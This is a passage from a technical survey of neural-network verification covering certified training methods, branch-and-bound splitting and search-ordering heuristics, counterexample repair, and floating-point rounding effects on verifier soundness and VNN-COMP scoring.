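Salman and colleagues' results show that certified training can improve real robustness as well as tighten the bounds. At ε = 0.1, the certified network's true error under attack was 14.45%, compared with at least 16.25% for the adversarially trained network. Its error on unaltered images was higher, at 4.09% compared with 3.33%. At ε = 0.3, the certified network's abstract counterexamples were almost never misleading, but it misclassified 39% of unaltered images.

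*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that the best methods now compute the verified loss with interval arithmetic, even though it is looser than the bound Wong and Kolter used. Training this way is less stable. Gowal and colleagues' original method gradually widened the input box over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one. CROWN-IBP starts with interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and back-substitution for the output, and moves towards interval arithmetic alone as training proceeds.

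### Adversaries inside the network

Adversarial training can underestimate the worst-case loss because PGD may miss the worst input, and certified training can overestimate it by including behaviour the network cannot produce. *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunović and Vechev, 2020) combines the two in a method called COLT. COLT relaxes the first few layers to get a region of possible hidden activations, then uses gradient search to look for the point in that region with the highest loss, computing the remaining layers exactly. It trains the later layers on these points, then freezes the next layer and repeats.

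In Network C, with the triangle relaxation on the first layer, this adversary could find the impossible point h₁ = h₂ = 0.5, which gives y = 0.5. The resulting abstract counterexample has no residuals after the first layer.

COLT reached 78.4% ordinary accuracy and 60.5% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust. The best earlier results that Balunović and Vechev cited were 71.5% and 54.0%.

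TAPS, from *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training* by Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), also places the adversary inside the network. It uses interval arithmetic for the first part of the network and gradient search for the rest, but trains both parts together instead of freezing layers one by one. In Network C, interval arithmetic lets h₁ and h₂ each take any value from 0 to 1, so the adversary can choose 1 for both and reach y = 1, twice what it could reach under the triangle relaxation. TAPS's loss is not a sound upper bound, because gradient search may miss the worst point in the region. This doesn't affect the soundness of the final certificates, which a separate verifier computes after training. TAPS reached 22% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, with ε = 1/255.

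Later methods mix the two kinds of loss more directly. SABR uses PGD to choose the centre of a smaller box inside the allowed one, then propagates intervals from the smaller box. This excludes some of the impossible behaviour but also ignores some allowed inputs. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the verified loss and the loss at the input PGD finds. The MTL-IBP networks in VNN-COMP 2026 have certified accuracies of up to 66.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 28.35% on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255. Both are higher than the COLT and TAPS results, but differences in architecture, tuning and verifiers may account for some of the improvement.

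AI alignment research has a similar idea for preventing rare but catastrophic behaviour that ordinary testing might not trigger. *Worst-case guarantees* (Christiano, 2019) suggests letting an adversary propose pseudo-inputs, which describe a situation without specifying a complete input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) develops this into a training scheme in which an overseer estimates how likely such a situation is and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. The approach requires that the adversary can find a pseudo-input revealing the problem whenever the model would fail on a real input, and that a good model can behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.

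Latent adversarial training changes a model's hidden activations directly. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, searched for small changes that caused bad outputs and trained models to behave well despite them. In tests on image and text models, this usually improved both resistance to new attacks and ordinary performance compared with adversarial training on inputs. Neither latent adversarial training nor an overseer's estimates give a sound bound, because a gradient search can miss the worst change to the activations and the estimates can be wrong.

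### The cost in accuracy

Penalising behaviour that no input triggers uses up some of the network's capacity to fit the data. Kaulen and colleagues note that certified training generally gives much lower ordinary accuracy than conventional training. Some of this loss may come from making the network more robust, since adversarial training also trades accuracy for robustness. The weight on the verified loss controls how much accuracy is traded for provability. With a low enough weight, MTL-IBP becomes plain adversarial training, which gives high ordinary accuracy and very little certified accuracy.

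Papers in this field have usually compared methods at one balance between the two accuracies. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned IBP (Gowal and colleagues' method), CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP automatically across the whole range. CROWN-IBP, published in 2020, gained nearly six percentage points of ordinary accuracy over its best earlier results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. At 8/255 the methods performed similarly, and the older ones were still among the best when ordinary accuracy mattered most. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this larger radius has stalled. They also found that tuning on the test images, a common practice, inflates results. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, tuning on separate images always gave worse trade-offs.

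Certified training does not remove the whole band. In Ladner and colleagues' tests, the six image classifiers that α,β-CROWN could not fully settle were trained with MTL-IBP, a certified training method. The table gives each classifier's results as percentages of 10,000 test images.

| Dataset and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
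| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

The undecided images can make it impossible to tell which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But if every undecided image were safe, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%.

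More computing time may not help much. On CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change the comparison between training methods. At ε = 2/255, the shorter limit reduced the total verification time for MTL-IBP from 1,311 hours to 208. They recommend developing training methods that produce networks a verifier can check quickly, instead of giving verifiers more time for the hardest images.

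## What can a verifier do with a candidate that fails the check?

When a candidate input satisfies the property on the real network, the abstract counterexample is spurious and the property is still undecided. The verifier can discard the candidate or use its node values, which contain information about where the relaxation is loose. It can tighten the relaxation there, adjust the values until they match a real run of the network, or compare them across subproblems to decide where a violation is most likely.

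### Splitting Network A

With the property that y stays below 2.5, the linear program for Network A can return x = (1, 0) with both activations at 1.5 and y = 3. Both neurons are violated, so suppose the verifier splits on the first one. In the "off" half h₁ = 0, and y is at most z₂/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2. That half is proved. In the "on" half h₁ = z₁, which gives:

$$y \le (x_1 + x_2) + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 = 1 + 1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2 \le 3$$

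The bound on this half is no better than before the split, even with l and u recomputed, because z₂ still ranges from −2 to 2 when z₁ is positive. But the assignment is now at x = (1, 1) and the whole residual is on the second neuron, so the verifier splits on that neuron next.

| Subproblem | Largest y | An input where it occurs | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 3 | (1, 0) | 0.5 and 0.5 |
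| First neuron off | 2 | (1, −1) | 0 and 0 |
| First neuron on | 3 | (1, 1) | 0 and 1 |
| Both on | 2 | (1, 0) | 0 and 0 |
| First on, second off | 2 | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 |

The three subproblems that the verifier does not split further all have a largest y of 2, which proves the property.

Each split was on a violated neuron, so it removed the current assignment from both halves. After the first split, the tied solution at (1, 1) replaced that assignment because the first neuron was already correct there. Splitting a neuron with no residual would have left the assignment in one half with the same margin, unless recomputed bounds on other neurons excluded it.

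Gokavarapu proves that closing both halves closes the parent problem. His lemma requires the halves to be disjoint, but his constraints for "on" and "off" both allow z = 0. This overlap doesn't affect the result, because the proof relies only on the halves together covering the parent.

When his verifier finds that a set of on/off choices has no solution, such as turning off both of Network A's neurons when x₁ is at least 0.5, it also records that at least one of those choices must be wrong. It can then skip any later subproblem that repeats them all. The verifier can reuse this rule elsewhere in the search only if the rule's proof did not rely on constraints local to one subproblem.

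### Does the counterexample help choose the split?

A trained network may have hundreds of violated neurons, and the order in which a verifier splits them can change the number of subproblems by orders of magnitude. The usual rules for choosing the next split don't use a counterexample. BaBSR, from Bunel and colleagues' work on branch and bound, uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help. FSB tries out promising splits and keeps the best, which takes more time per split.

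Li, Song and Li argue that such rules can choose a neuron whose triangle is wide overall but tight at the point that matters. Their example has two neurons with the same weight in the output:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation range | −2 to 18 | −4 to 4 |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| Pre-activation at the counterexample | 8 | 0 |
| Upper line there | 9 | 2 |
| Real ReLU there | 8 | 0 |
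| Gap | 1 | 2 |

A rule based on width would split neuron A, whose range is 2.5 times as wide, although neuron B contributes twice the error. However, a rule could choose B without a counterexample. A triangle's gap is largest at z = 0, where it is 1.8 for neuron A and 2 for neuron B, so ranking neurons by their largest gap would also select B. The counterexample changes that choice only if it lies where B's triangle is narrow. At a pre-activation of 3.6, for instance, B's gap is only 0.2, and A is the better choice.

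Their tool, DRG-BaB, gives each unstable neuron j this score:

$$\text{score}_j = \begin{cases} |A_j| \cdot \big(\text{upper}_j(z_j^*) - \max(0, z_j^*)\big) & \text{if } A_j < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } A_j \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

Aⱼ is the neuron's coefficient in back-substitution, and zⱼ\* is its pre-activation at the corner that minimises the linear bound. In Network A the corner is (1, −1), the pre-activations are 0 and 2, and both coefficients are −1. The gaps are 1 and 0, so the tool splits the first neuron. In the "on" half, the corner moves to (1, 1) and the second neuron gets the higher score, so the tool splits it next. The same two splits proved the property above.

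For a first-layer neuron with a negative coefficient, the gap is the residual from the completed assignment. In deeper layers the two may differ, because zⱼ\* in the paper's notation depends only on the input, as it does when the network is run, while the completed assignment carries errors forward from earlier layers.

Neurons with positive coefficients score zero because back-substitution uses their lower lines, whose slopes the verifier can tune. It cannot tune the upper lines, so only a split can tighten those. Li, Song and Li present this as a hypothesis and test it, but it follows from complementary slackness when the slopes are optimal. In that case, if Aⱼ is positive, the dual solution puts weight only on the triangle's lower sides at that neuron. Every optimal solution of the linear program then lies on a lower side, and the lower sides are the graph of the ReLU. The residual is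 therefore zero, and splitting that neuron would not remove the assignment.

The corner is not always an optimal solution, so it can have a gap at such a neuron even when the solver's answer would not. Including these gaps in the score greatly increased the number of branches in the experiments. On the problems that both versions solved, the average rose from 9 to 976 on one network, from 227 to 1,334 on another, and from 578 to 43,855 on a third. The score with these gaps used fewer branches than the one-sided score on only one of 292 problems.

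The comparison with BaBSR and FSB ran inside α,β-CROWN on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. The table gives the means.

| Network | Branches: BaBSR | Branches: DRG-BaB | Branches: FSB | Seconds: BaBSR | Seconds: DRG-BaB | Seconds: FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 9.80 | 7.07 | 10.27 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 25.18 | 30.90 | 19.61 |
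| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 40.66 | 29.37 | 26.11 |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 8.53 | 9.64 | 8.40 |

A few hard problems dominate these mean branch counts. On Deep, the median is one branch for BaBSR and none for DRG-BaB, so the drop in the mean from 1,699 to 8 comes from a minority of problems. On Wide, DRG-BaB has the lower median, 4 against 5, and is at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of the problems, yet its mean is more than 50% higher. With about 100 problems per network, the difference on Wide is about 1.9 million branches in total. One variant of the method had a median of 984,787 branches on that network, so two runs of that size could account for the whole difference. FSB had the fewest branches on all four networks, but DRG-BaB was faster on Deep because each of its splits takes less time.

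An ablation shows how much of the gain comes from the counterexample. One variant measured the gap at the centre of the input box, and another measured it at z = 0, where each triangle is loosest. A third kept the corner but replaced the back-substitution coefficients with the real network's gradients.

| Where the gap is measured | Coefficients | Mean branches, Deep | Mean branches, Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
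| Corner | Back-substitution | 8 | 52,884 |
| Centre of the box | Back-substitution | 11 | 79,847 |
| Loosest point of each triangle | Back-substitution | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Corner | Real gradient | 310,939 | 695,209 |

The coefficients matter most. A real gradient is zero wherever a neuron is off, even if the neuron's upper line is adding error to the bound. The counterexample matters much less. On Deep, measuring the gap at the centre of the box, which uses no counterexample, keeps almost all of the improvement over BaBSR. On Wide, measuring it at the corner takes about a third fewer branches than at the centre, but the medians are the same and both versions average more branches than BaBSR.

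Li, Song and Li's results support the claim that the counterexample is a somewhat better place than the centre to measure the relaxation's error. This is weaker than their own claim that the counterexample is a precise witness to that error. They did not test a solver's optimum, which might do better than the corner.

### Tightening bounds only where violations could be

DeepSRGR, a tool by Yang and colleagues, uses the whole set of abstract counterexamples instead of a single one. It adds the constraint that the margin is zero or less to a failed DeepPoly analysis, then solves linear programs to find the smallest and largest value of each input and each unstable pre-activation in the remaining region. It reruns DeepPoly with these tighter bounds and repeats the cycle up to five times. If the region becomes empty or the new margin bound is positive, the property holds.

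One round is enough for Network A with a threshold of 2.5:

1. The relaxation allows y to reach 2.5 only if x₁ + 2 is at least 2.5, so every abstract counterexample has x₁ ≥ 0.5.
2. With x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ between −1 and 1, both pre-activations lie between −0.5 and 2.
3. The top line of each triangle becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4.
4. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8, which is at most 2.4.

The new bounds are wrong for most of the box. At (−1, −1), for example, z₁ is −2. But the bounds would hold at any input that violates the property. Since y cannot reach 2.5 under these bounds, no such input exists.

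Proving the true property y < 0.6 for network B takes two rounds of narrowing the input interval. The relaxation gives y ≤ 1 − 0.5|x|, so abstract counterexamples exist only within 0.8 of zero. On that smaller interval, the largest y in the relaxation is 0.8, and the abstract counterexamples lie within 0.4 of zero. Narrowing the interval again lowers the largest y to 0.4, which proves the property. The triangle relaxation could not prove it on the whole interval, but it can after the verifier discards inputs where the relaxation already rules out a violation. For the false property y < 0.4, the relaxation allows a violation at every input, so the verifier cannot discard any inputs and the result is undecided.

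The paper's example has one unstable neuron and two inputs. The lower bound on the margin rises from −0.5 to 0.25 after one round, and the true minimum is 0.5.

For classifiers, DeepSRGR checks each rival label separately, starting with the ones that look easiest to rule out. After ruling out a label, it adds that fact as a constraint when checking the rest. It can also require the margin to be exactly zero instead of zero or less, because the network's output changes continuously. If the original image has a positive margin and another allowed image has a negative one, some image between them has a margin of zero.

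Yang and colleagues tested robustness on 50 MNIST images per network, with a radius chosen to be difficult for each:

| Hidden layers × neurons | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Mean seconds, DeepSRGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 |
| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 |

The extra proofs take a lot of computation because each round solves two linear programs for every input and every unstable neuron. The slowest run took about 17 hours on a server that used up to 96 processes at once. Raising the limit from 5 rounds to 20 settled only two of the 15 images left unproved on the smallest network, and raising it to 50 settled no more.

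When DeepSRGR cannot empty the region, it can still give an upper bound on the share of allowed inputs that violate the property. All violations lie inside the box of inputs that the linear programs found, so the bound is that box's share of the allowed inputs. In Network A with a threshold of 1.8, repeated rounds narrow the region towards x₁ ≥ 0.78, about 11% of the original box. The real violations fill 5.25% of the original box. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks, DeepSRGR's upper bound was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's in over 75% of the runs.

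### Repairing the assignment

An abstract counterexample with no residuals and correct affine equations is a real run, so a verifier can also leave the relaxation alone and try to remove the residuals. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex*, which extends the simplex method for linear programs. Reluplex treats z and h as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Its main loop works as follows:

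1. Find values that satisfy all the linear constraints, including the violation of the property.
2. If every ReLU is correct, return the input as a concrete counterexample.
3. Otherwise, choose a violated ReLU and repair it, either by changing h to max(0, z) or by changing z to h.
4. If the repair pushes another variable outside its bounds, use simplex steps to bring it back, then return to step 2.
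5. If the same ReLU keeps breaking, split on it.

In Network A with a threshold of 1.8, the spurious candidate x = (0, 0) has both activations at 0.9 and y = 1.8. Raising z₁ to 0.9 repairs the first neuron and moves the input to (0.45, 0.45). Raising z₂ to 0.9 repairs the second and moves the input to (0.9, 0). Both activations now match their ReLU outputs and the real output is 1.8, so the candidate has become a concrete counterexample. If the first repair had instead lowered h₁ to 0, y would have dropped to 0.9, and simplex steps would have had to restore the violation.

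Repairs can repeat endlessly if the property is true. With a threshold of 2.5, let both activations be 1.25. Raising z₁ to 1.25 forces z₂ down to 0.75, because the box limits z₁ + z₂ to 2. Raising z₂ to 1.25 then forces z₁ down to 0.75, which violates the first neuron's ReLU constraint again. Reluplex therefore needs step 5, which ends the cycle by splitting on a ReLU that is repeatedly violated. If none of the resulting subproblems has a solution, the property holds.

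Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) replaced repairs of single neurons with a measure of the total error, in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*. For any assignment in the triangle relaxation, the sum of infeasibilities is the sum of the residuals:

$$S = \sum_i \min(h_i,\; h_i - z_i)$$

The first term in each minimum is the residual if the neuron should be off, and the second is the residual if it should be on. S is never negative in the relaxation. If the constraints also require a violation of the property, a point with S = 0 is a concrete counterexample.

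A linear program can't minimise S directly because each term is a minimum of two expressions. But choosing one expression per neuron gives a linear cost, and the smallest value over all 2ⁿ choices is the smallest S. The DeepSoI algorithm searches these choices at random:

1. Choose on or off for each unstable neuron and minimise the resulting linear cost over the relaxation.
2. If the cost is zero, return the input as a concrete counterexample.
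3. Otherwise, change the choice for one neuron and solve again.
4. Keep the change if it lowers the cost. If it raises the cost, keep it with a probability that falls as the increase grows.
5. After enough rejected changes, stop and let branch and bound split the problem.

The algorithm sometimes accepts a change that brings no improvement, because a search that required improvement at every step can get stuck before it finds a counterexample, as it would in Network B. For the false property y < 0.4, the linear program's candidate is x = 0, which satisfies the property. With "off" chosen for all four neurons, the lowest cost is 0.4, also at x = 0. Changing any single neuron to "on" leaves the lowest cost at 0.4. Changing both h₁ and h₃ to "on" brings it to zero at x = 0.8, where the real output is 0.4 and the property fails.

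If the property is true, the cost cannot reach zero. In Network A with a threshold of 2.5, the lowest cost is 2.5 when both neurons are off and 0.5 for each of the other three on/off choices. Checking all four choices would prove the property, but a random search that stops early would not. Wu and colleagues therefore run DeepSoI inside a complete search, where it also helps choose splits by estimating how strongly each neuron affects the total error. They report that this significantly improved an existing complete verifier and outperformed other complete verifiers of the time.

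### Ordering the search

Branch and bound has to decide which subproblem to work on next as well as which neuron to split. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, use abstract violations for this decision. Their tool, Oliva, gives each undecided subproblem a score for its "counterexample potentiality":

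$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{number of splits so far}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}$$

K is the number of ReLUs in the network, p̂ is the subproblem's margin bound and p̂ₘᵢₙ is the minimum used to scale it. Because both bounds are negative, a larger abstract violation gives a higher score. The first term is included because each split removes some of the relaxation's error, so a bound that is still negative after many splits is stronger evidence of a real violation.

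The greedy version of Oliva always expands the subproblem with the highest score. Another version is based on simulated annealing, a search method that makes many random choices at first and fewer later, so that a misleading early score does less harm. Both versions run each subproblem's candidate through the real network.

The tests covered 690 robustness problems on two MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each problem. One baseline used the same relaxation and splitting rule as Oliva but took subproblems in the order they arose. That baseline solved 276 problems, and greedy Oliva solved 539. Oliva's median speedup was 2.2 times and its largest was 81 times. Oliva was faster than the baseline on problems with violations and about as fast where the property held.

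Greedy Oliva also solved more problems than α,β-CROWN (307) and NeuralSAT (343). The authors describe an eight-core machine and mention no GPU, so these results are weak evidence of how the tools compare on the hardware α,β-CROWN was designed for.

It is less clear that the order works because of the size of the abstract violation. The CIFAR-10 networks have at least 3,172 ReLUs, so the depth fraction is less than 0.01 for a subproblem 30 splits deep, and with the default λ of 0.5 the order depends almost entirely on the bound. But when Zhang, Bandara and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, the average speedup stayed between 3.39 and 4.69 times, even at λ = 1, where the score ignores the bound. Much of the gain may therefore come from going deep early instead of working through the tree level by level.

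The bound can also misdirect the search. Adding a pair of neurons to Network B that cancel each other raised its abstract violation by 50 without changing its output. If the relaxation of such neurons is loose in only one half of a split, the search will visit that half first, whether or not it contains a violation.

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, an earlier paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, an overlapping team, applies the idea to networks that have changed slightly, for instance through pruning or lower-precision weights. Their tool keeps the tree of subproblems from the original network and uses its scores to order the search on the new one. In one small example, the old tree is misleading, and the greedy version needs six bound calculations to find a violation, while a version that also explores less promising subproblems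 needs four. Across 1,445 problems, the tool did best when a violation existed and matched Ivan, an earlier incremental verifier, when there was none.

Attack researchers had already searched for violations over the on/off patterns of neurons. *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (2022), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, introduced BaB-Attack for problems where gradient attacks on the input fail. It uses bound propagation to rank subproblems, but keeps only a limited number of promising ones at each level. It also collects inputs from quick attacks that came close to a violation, fixes many neurons to the states they have on those inputs, and searches over the rest. BaB-Attack found violations that existing attacks had missed, and was faster than attacks based on mixed-integer solvers. It cannot prove a property, because it discards some subproblems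 without searching them.

### Which verdicts each method can reach

| Method | Can prove the property | Can find a violation | Always finishes, given enough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting, with any rule for choosing neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSRGR | Yes | No | No |
| Reluplex, repairs with splits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSoI without splits | Only if the relaxation already does | Yes | No |
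| DeepSoI inside branch and bound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Oliva | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BaB-Attack | No | Yes | No |

The last column refers to reaching a verdict, assuming exact arithmetic and an exact linear program once every neuron is fixed. DeepSRGR returns only "proved" or "unknown", although a verifier could test the inputs from its linear programs as candidate counterexamples by running them through the real network.

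None of these methods improves the exponential worst case of branch and bound, and which ones help depends on whether the property is true. If it is true, the verifier has to close every subproblem, so changing the order saves nothing unless the verifier learns constraints from some subproblems that close others. Better splits or tighter bounds can make the tree smaller. If the property is false, one concrete counterexample ends the search, so repairing assignments or visiting the right subproblem first can avoid most of the tree. Since it is not known in advance whether the property is true, there is reason to combine the methods, as DeepSoI does when it searches for a violation in each subproblem before splitting it.

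## Can a concrete counterexample be wrong?

Anyone can check a concrete counterexample by running the network on the input. But computers round numbers, solvers accept small errors, and two machines can compute different outputs from the same input. When the margin is close to zero, these effects can determine whether the input counts as a counterexample. Even when the violation is clear, a person looking at the input may not consider the output a mistake.

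### Rounding and solver tolerance

Linear-programming solvers accept a constraint as satisfied if the error is at most a small tolerance, for example 10⁻⁶. Take the property that Network A's output stays below 2.0000001, which is true because the largest output over the allowed inputs is 2. With that tolerance, a solver could return x = (1.000001, 0), where the output is 2.000002. This input breaks the property, but its x₁ is slightly above the limit of 1. Moving x₁ back to 1 gives an output of 2, which satisfies the property by a margin of 0.0000001.

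Mixed-integer solvers have a similar problem with the variable a that marks a neuron as on or off. If the solver accepts a = 0.999999 as 1, the constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − a) lets the activation exceed its pre-activation by a millionth of |l|. That is 0.000002 in Network A, but it would be 0.01 with a very loose bound of l = −10,000. Running the network removes this error because it recomputes every activation from the input.

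Running the network also involves rounding. Just above 2, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.00000024 apart, so a 32-bit program stores the threshold 2.0000001 as exactly 2. The table shows how four checkers would classify the input (1, 0), for which Network A outputs exactly 2. The last two use 64-bit numbers and a tolerance.

| Property | Real margin | 64-bit | 32-bit | Accepts margins up to 10⁻⁶ | Requires margins below −10⁻⁶ |
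|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y below 1.9999999 (false) | −10⁻⁷ | Violation | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| y below 2.0000001 (true) | 10⁻⁷ | No violation | Violation | Violation | No violation |
| y below 2.00001 (true) | 10⁻⁵ | No violation | No violation | No violation | No violation |

A checker with a strict tolerance rejects the real counterexample in the first row, and one with a lenient tolerance wrongly reports that the true property in the second row is false. All four checkers give the same result when the margin is well away from zero.

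### How VNN-COMP checks a counterexample

In VNN-COMP 2025, a tool that reported a violation had to submit the input and the network's output. Some tools left out the output, or gave one that differed from what the organisers computed with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. Kaulen and colleagues explain that, because the rules were ambiguous about such cases, the organisers ignored all the submitted outputs and recomputed them from the inputs. When tools disagreed, a reported violation counted as correct only if its input passed this check.

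Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs passed on one machine and failed on another. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years and attributed it to floating-point rounding. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ on the specification violation. The report does not say whether the tolerance also covers inputs slightly outside the box.

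The choice changed the number of answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

A more lenient check produces more errors because the tolerance makes more counterexamples valid, and each of these contradicts any tool's claim to have proved the same property. Each tool gained as many errors as it lost accepted proofs. In total, 433 answers went from correct proofs to errors.

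Some of those proofs may have been right. If a property holds with a smallest margin of 0.0000005, a correct proof of it would count as an error under the tolerance. The choice affected the ranking only by swapping fifth and sixth place. But wrong answers carry a heavy penalty, and NeuralSAT's total fell from 1,430.2 to 1,360.1.

Kaulen and colleagues deferred the decision on the rule to later competitions and suggested research on counterexamples that hold on all hardware. A verifier could often find one by continuing to search after its first violation until the margin is well below zero. This would not work if even the worst violation is tiny.

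### The verified network and the deployed one

Rounding can also undermine proofs. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that verifiers analyze a network in exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds its results. Rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0 when computed from left to right, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact 64-bit representation, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that does many additions in parallel may use a different order from one run to the next.

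Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for every output the deployed network could produce. They use a sum of fixed numbers to prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. The verifier computes the sum with intervals, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact sum. But if the deployed network can add the numbers in any order, its output can fall outside the interval for some choices of numbers and of the verifier's order of addition.

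A sum of four 32-bit numbers shows how this happens:

$$1 + 1 + 2^{24} - 2^{24} = 2, \qquad 2^{24} + 1 + 1 - 2^{24} = 0$$

When the terms are added from left to right, every step of the first calculation is exact, so the verifier's interval is the single number 2. In the second calculation, rounding to the nearest 32-bit number removes each 1, so a machine that adds in this order outputs 0, which is outside the verifier's interval.

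The verifier could get a valid lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest result. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always produce that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Their proof covers CROWN and DeepPoly, which reduce to interval arithmetic on a sum of fixed numbers. It also covers methods based on zonotopes (another kind of convex region), which give slightly wider intervals here.

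In a practical test, researchers modified an MNIST classifier so that it worked normally in some computing environments and mislabelled almost every image in others. The change in behaviour depended on numerical precision in some versions and on the order of addition in others. Accuracy was 98.11% in normal operation and 0.11% otherwise. One version running on a GPU switched between the two when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

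They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, with 100 images each. A configuration failed if it certified any image as robust.

| What the network reacts to | Environments where it misbehaved | Configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The precision the verifier did not use | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
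| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The six configurations that failed on the harder version were MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three forms of β-CROWN. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them passed. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because wider intervals or a different order of addition can happen to cover the bad output.

The precision result is the most practical, since it means that a proof for 64-bit arithmetic may not hold for the same network in 32-bit arithmetic. The hardest version never misbehaved in the environments tested, so its failure remains only a possibility. All these networks were built to be sensitive, so the tests don't show how often the verdict would change for an ordinary network. The disputed inputs in VNN-COMP suggest that it can happen when the margin is very small.

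An input can violate the property on the exact network but satisfy it on the deployed one, or the reverse. A counterexample to the exact network may also have coordinates that the deployed network cannot represent. The most relevant check is therefore to run the deployed network on the input, with the hardware and settings it will use.

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. They expect that one would need strong assumptions about the deployment, such as a fixed order of addition that the verifier can follow exactly. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit.

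### Solvers that round outward

A narrower problem is that many verifiers are not even theoretically sound, because they do not control their own rounding. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, presented a solver called JET in July 2026 that rounds every interval outward, on both CPUs and GPUs. JET works on the input box as follows:

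1. Narrow the range of each value, working forward from the inputs and backward from the requirement that the property fails. Drop the box if a range becomes empty.
2. Run the network on the midpoint of the box. If the property fails there, return the midpoint as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the box across its widest input and repeat. Set aside any box narrower than 10⁻⁶.
4. When no boxes are left to split, report a proof if none were set aside and "unknown" if some were.

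Tsao and Talbot base part of their case for JET on an error they found in Gurobi, a commercial solver that several verifiers use. They gave Gurobi a system of equations with sines and cosines and compared its answer with a small box that the interval solver IBEX guarantees to contain a solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the box. This is weak evidence about verifiers, because the problem did not involve a neural network and the values missed the box by less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴.

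A more relevant test used nine problems from SAT ReLU, a VNN-COMP benchmark with known answers. Each of its networks encodes a logical formula, and the property fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Tsao and Talbot turned off the verifiers' attacks and allowed five minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN reported two false properties as proved, one of them only when running on a CPU. PyRAT made the same two errors on a GPU, where it does not control rounding.

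JET gave no wrong answers, but it settled only those two problems and timed out on the other seven. PyRAT's rigorous CPU mode settled one. NeuralSAT, which has no guarantee against rounding errors, settled eight correctly.

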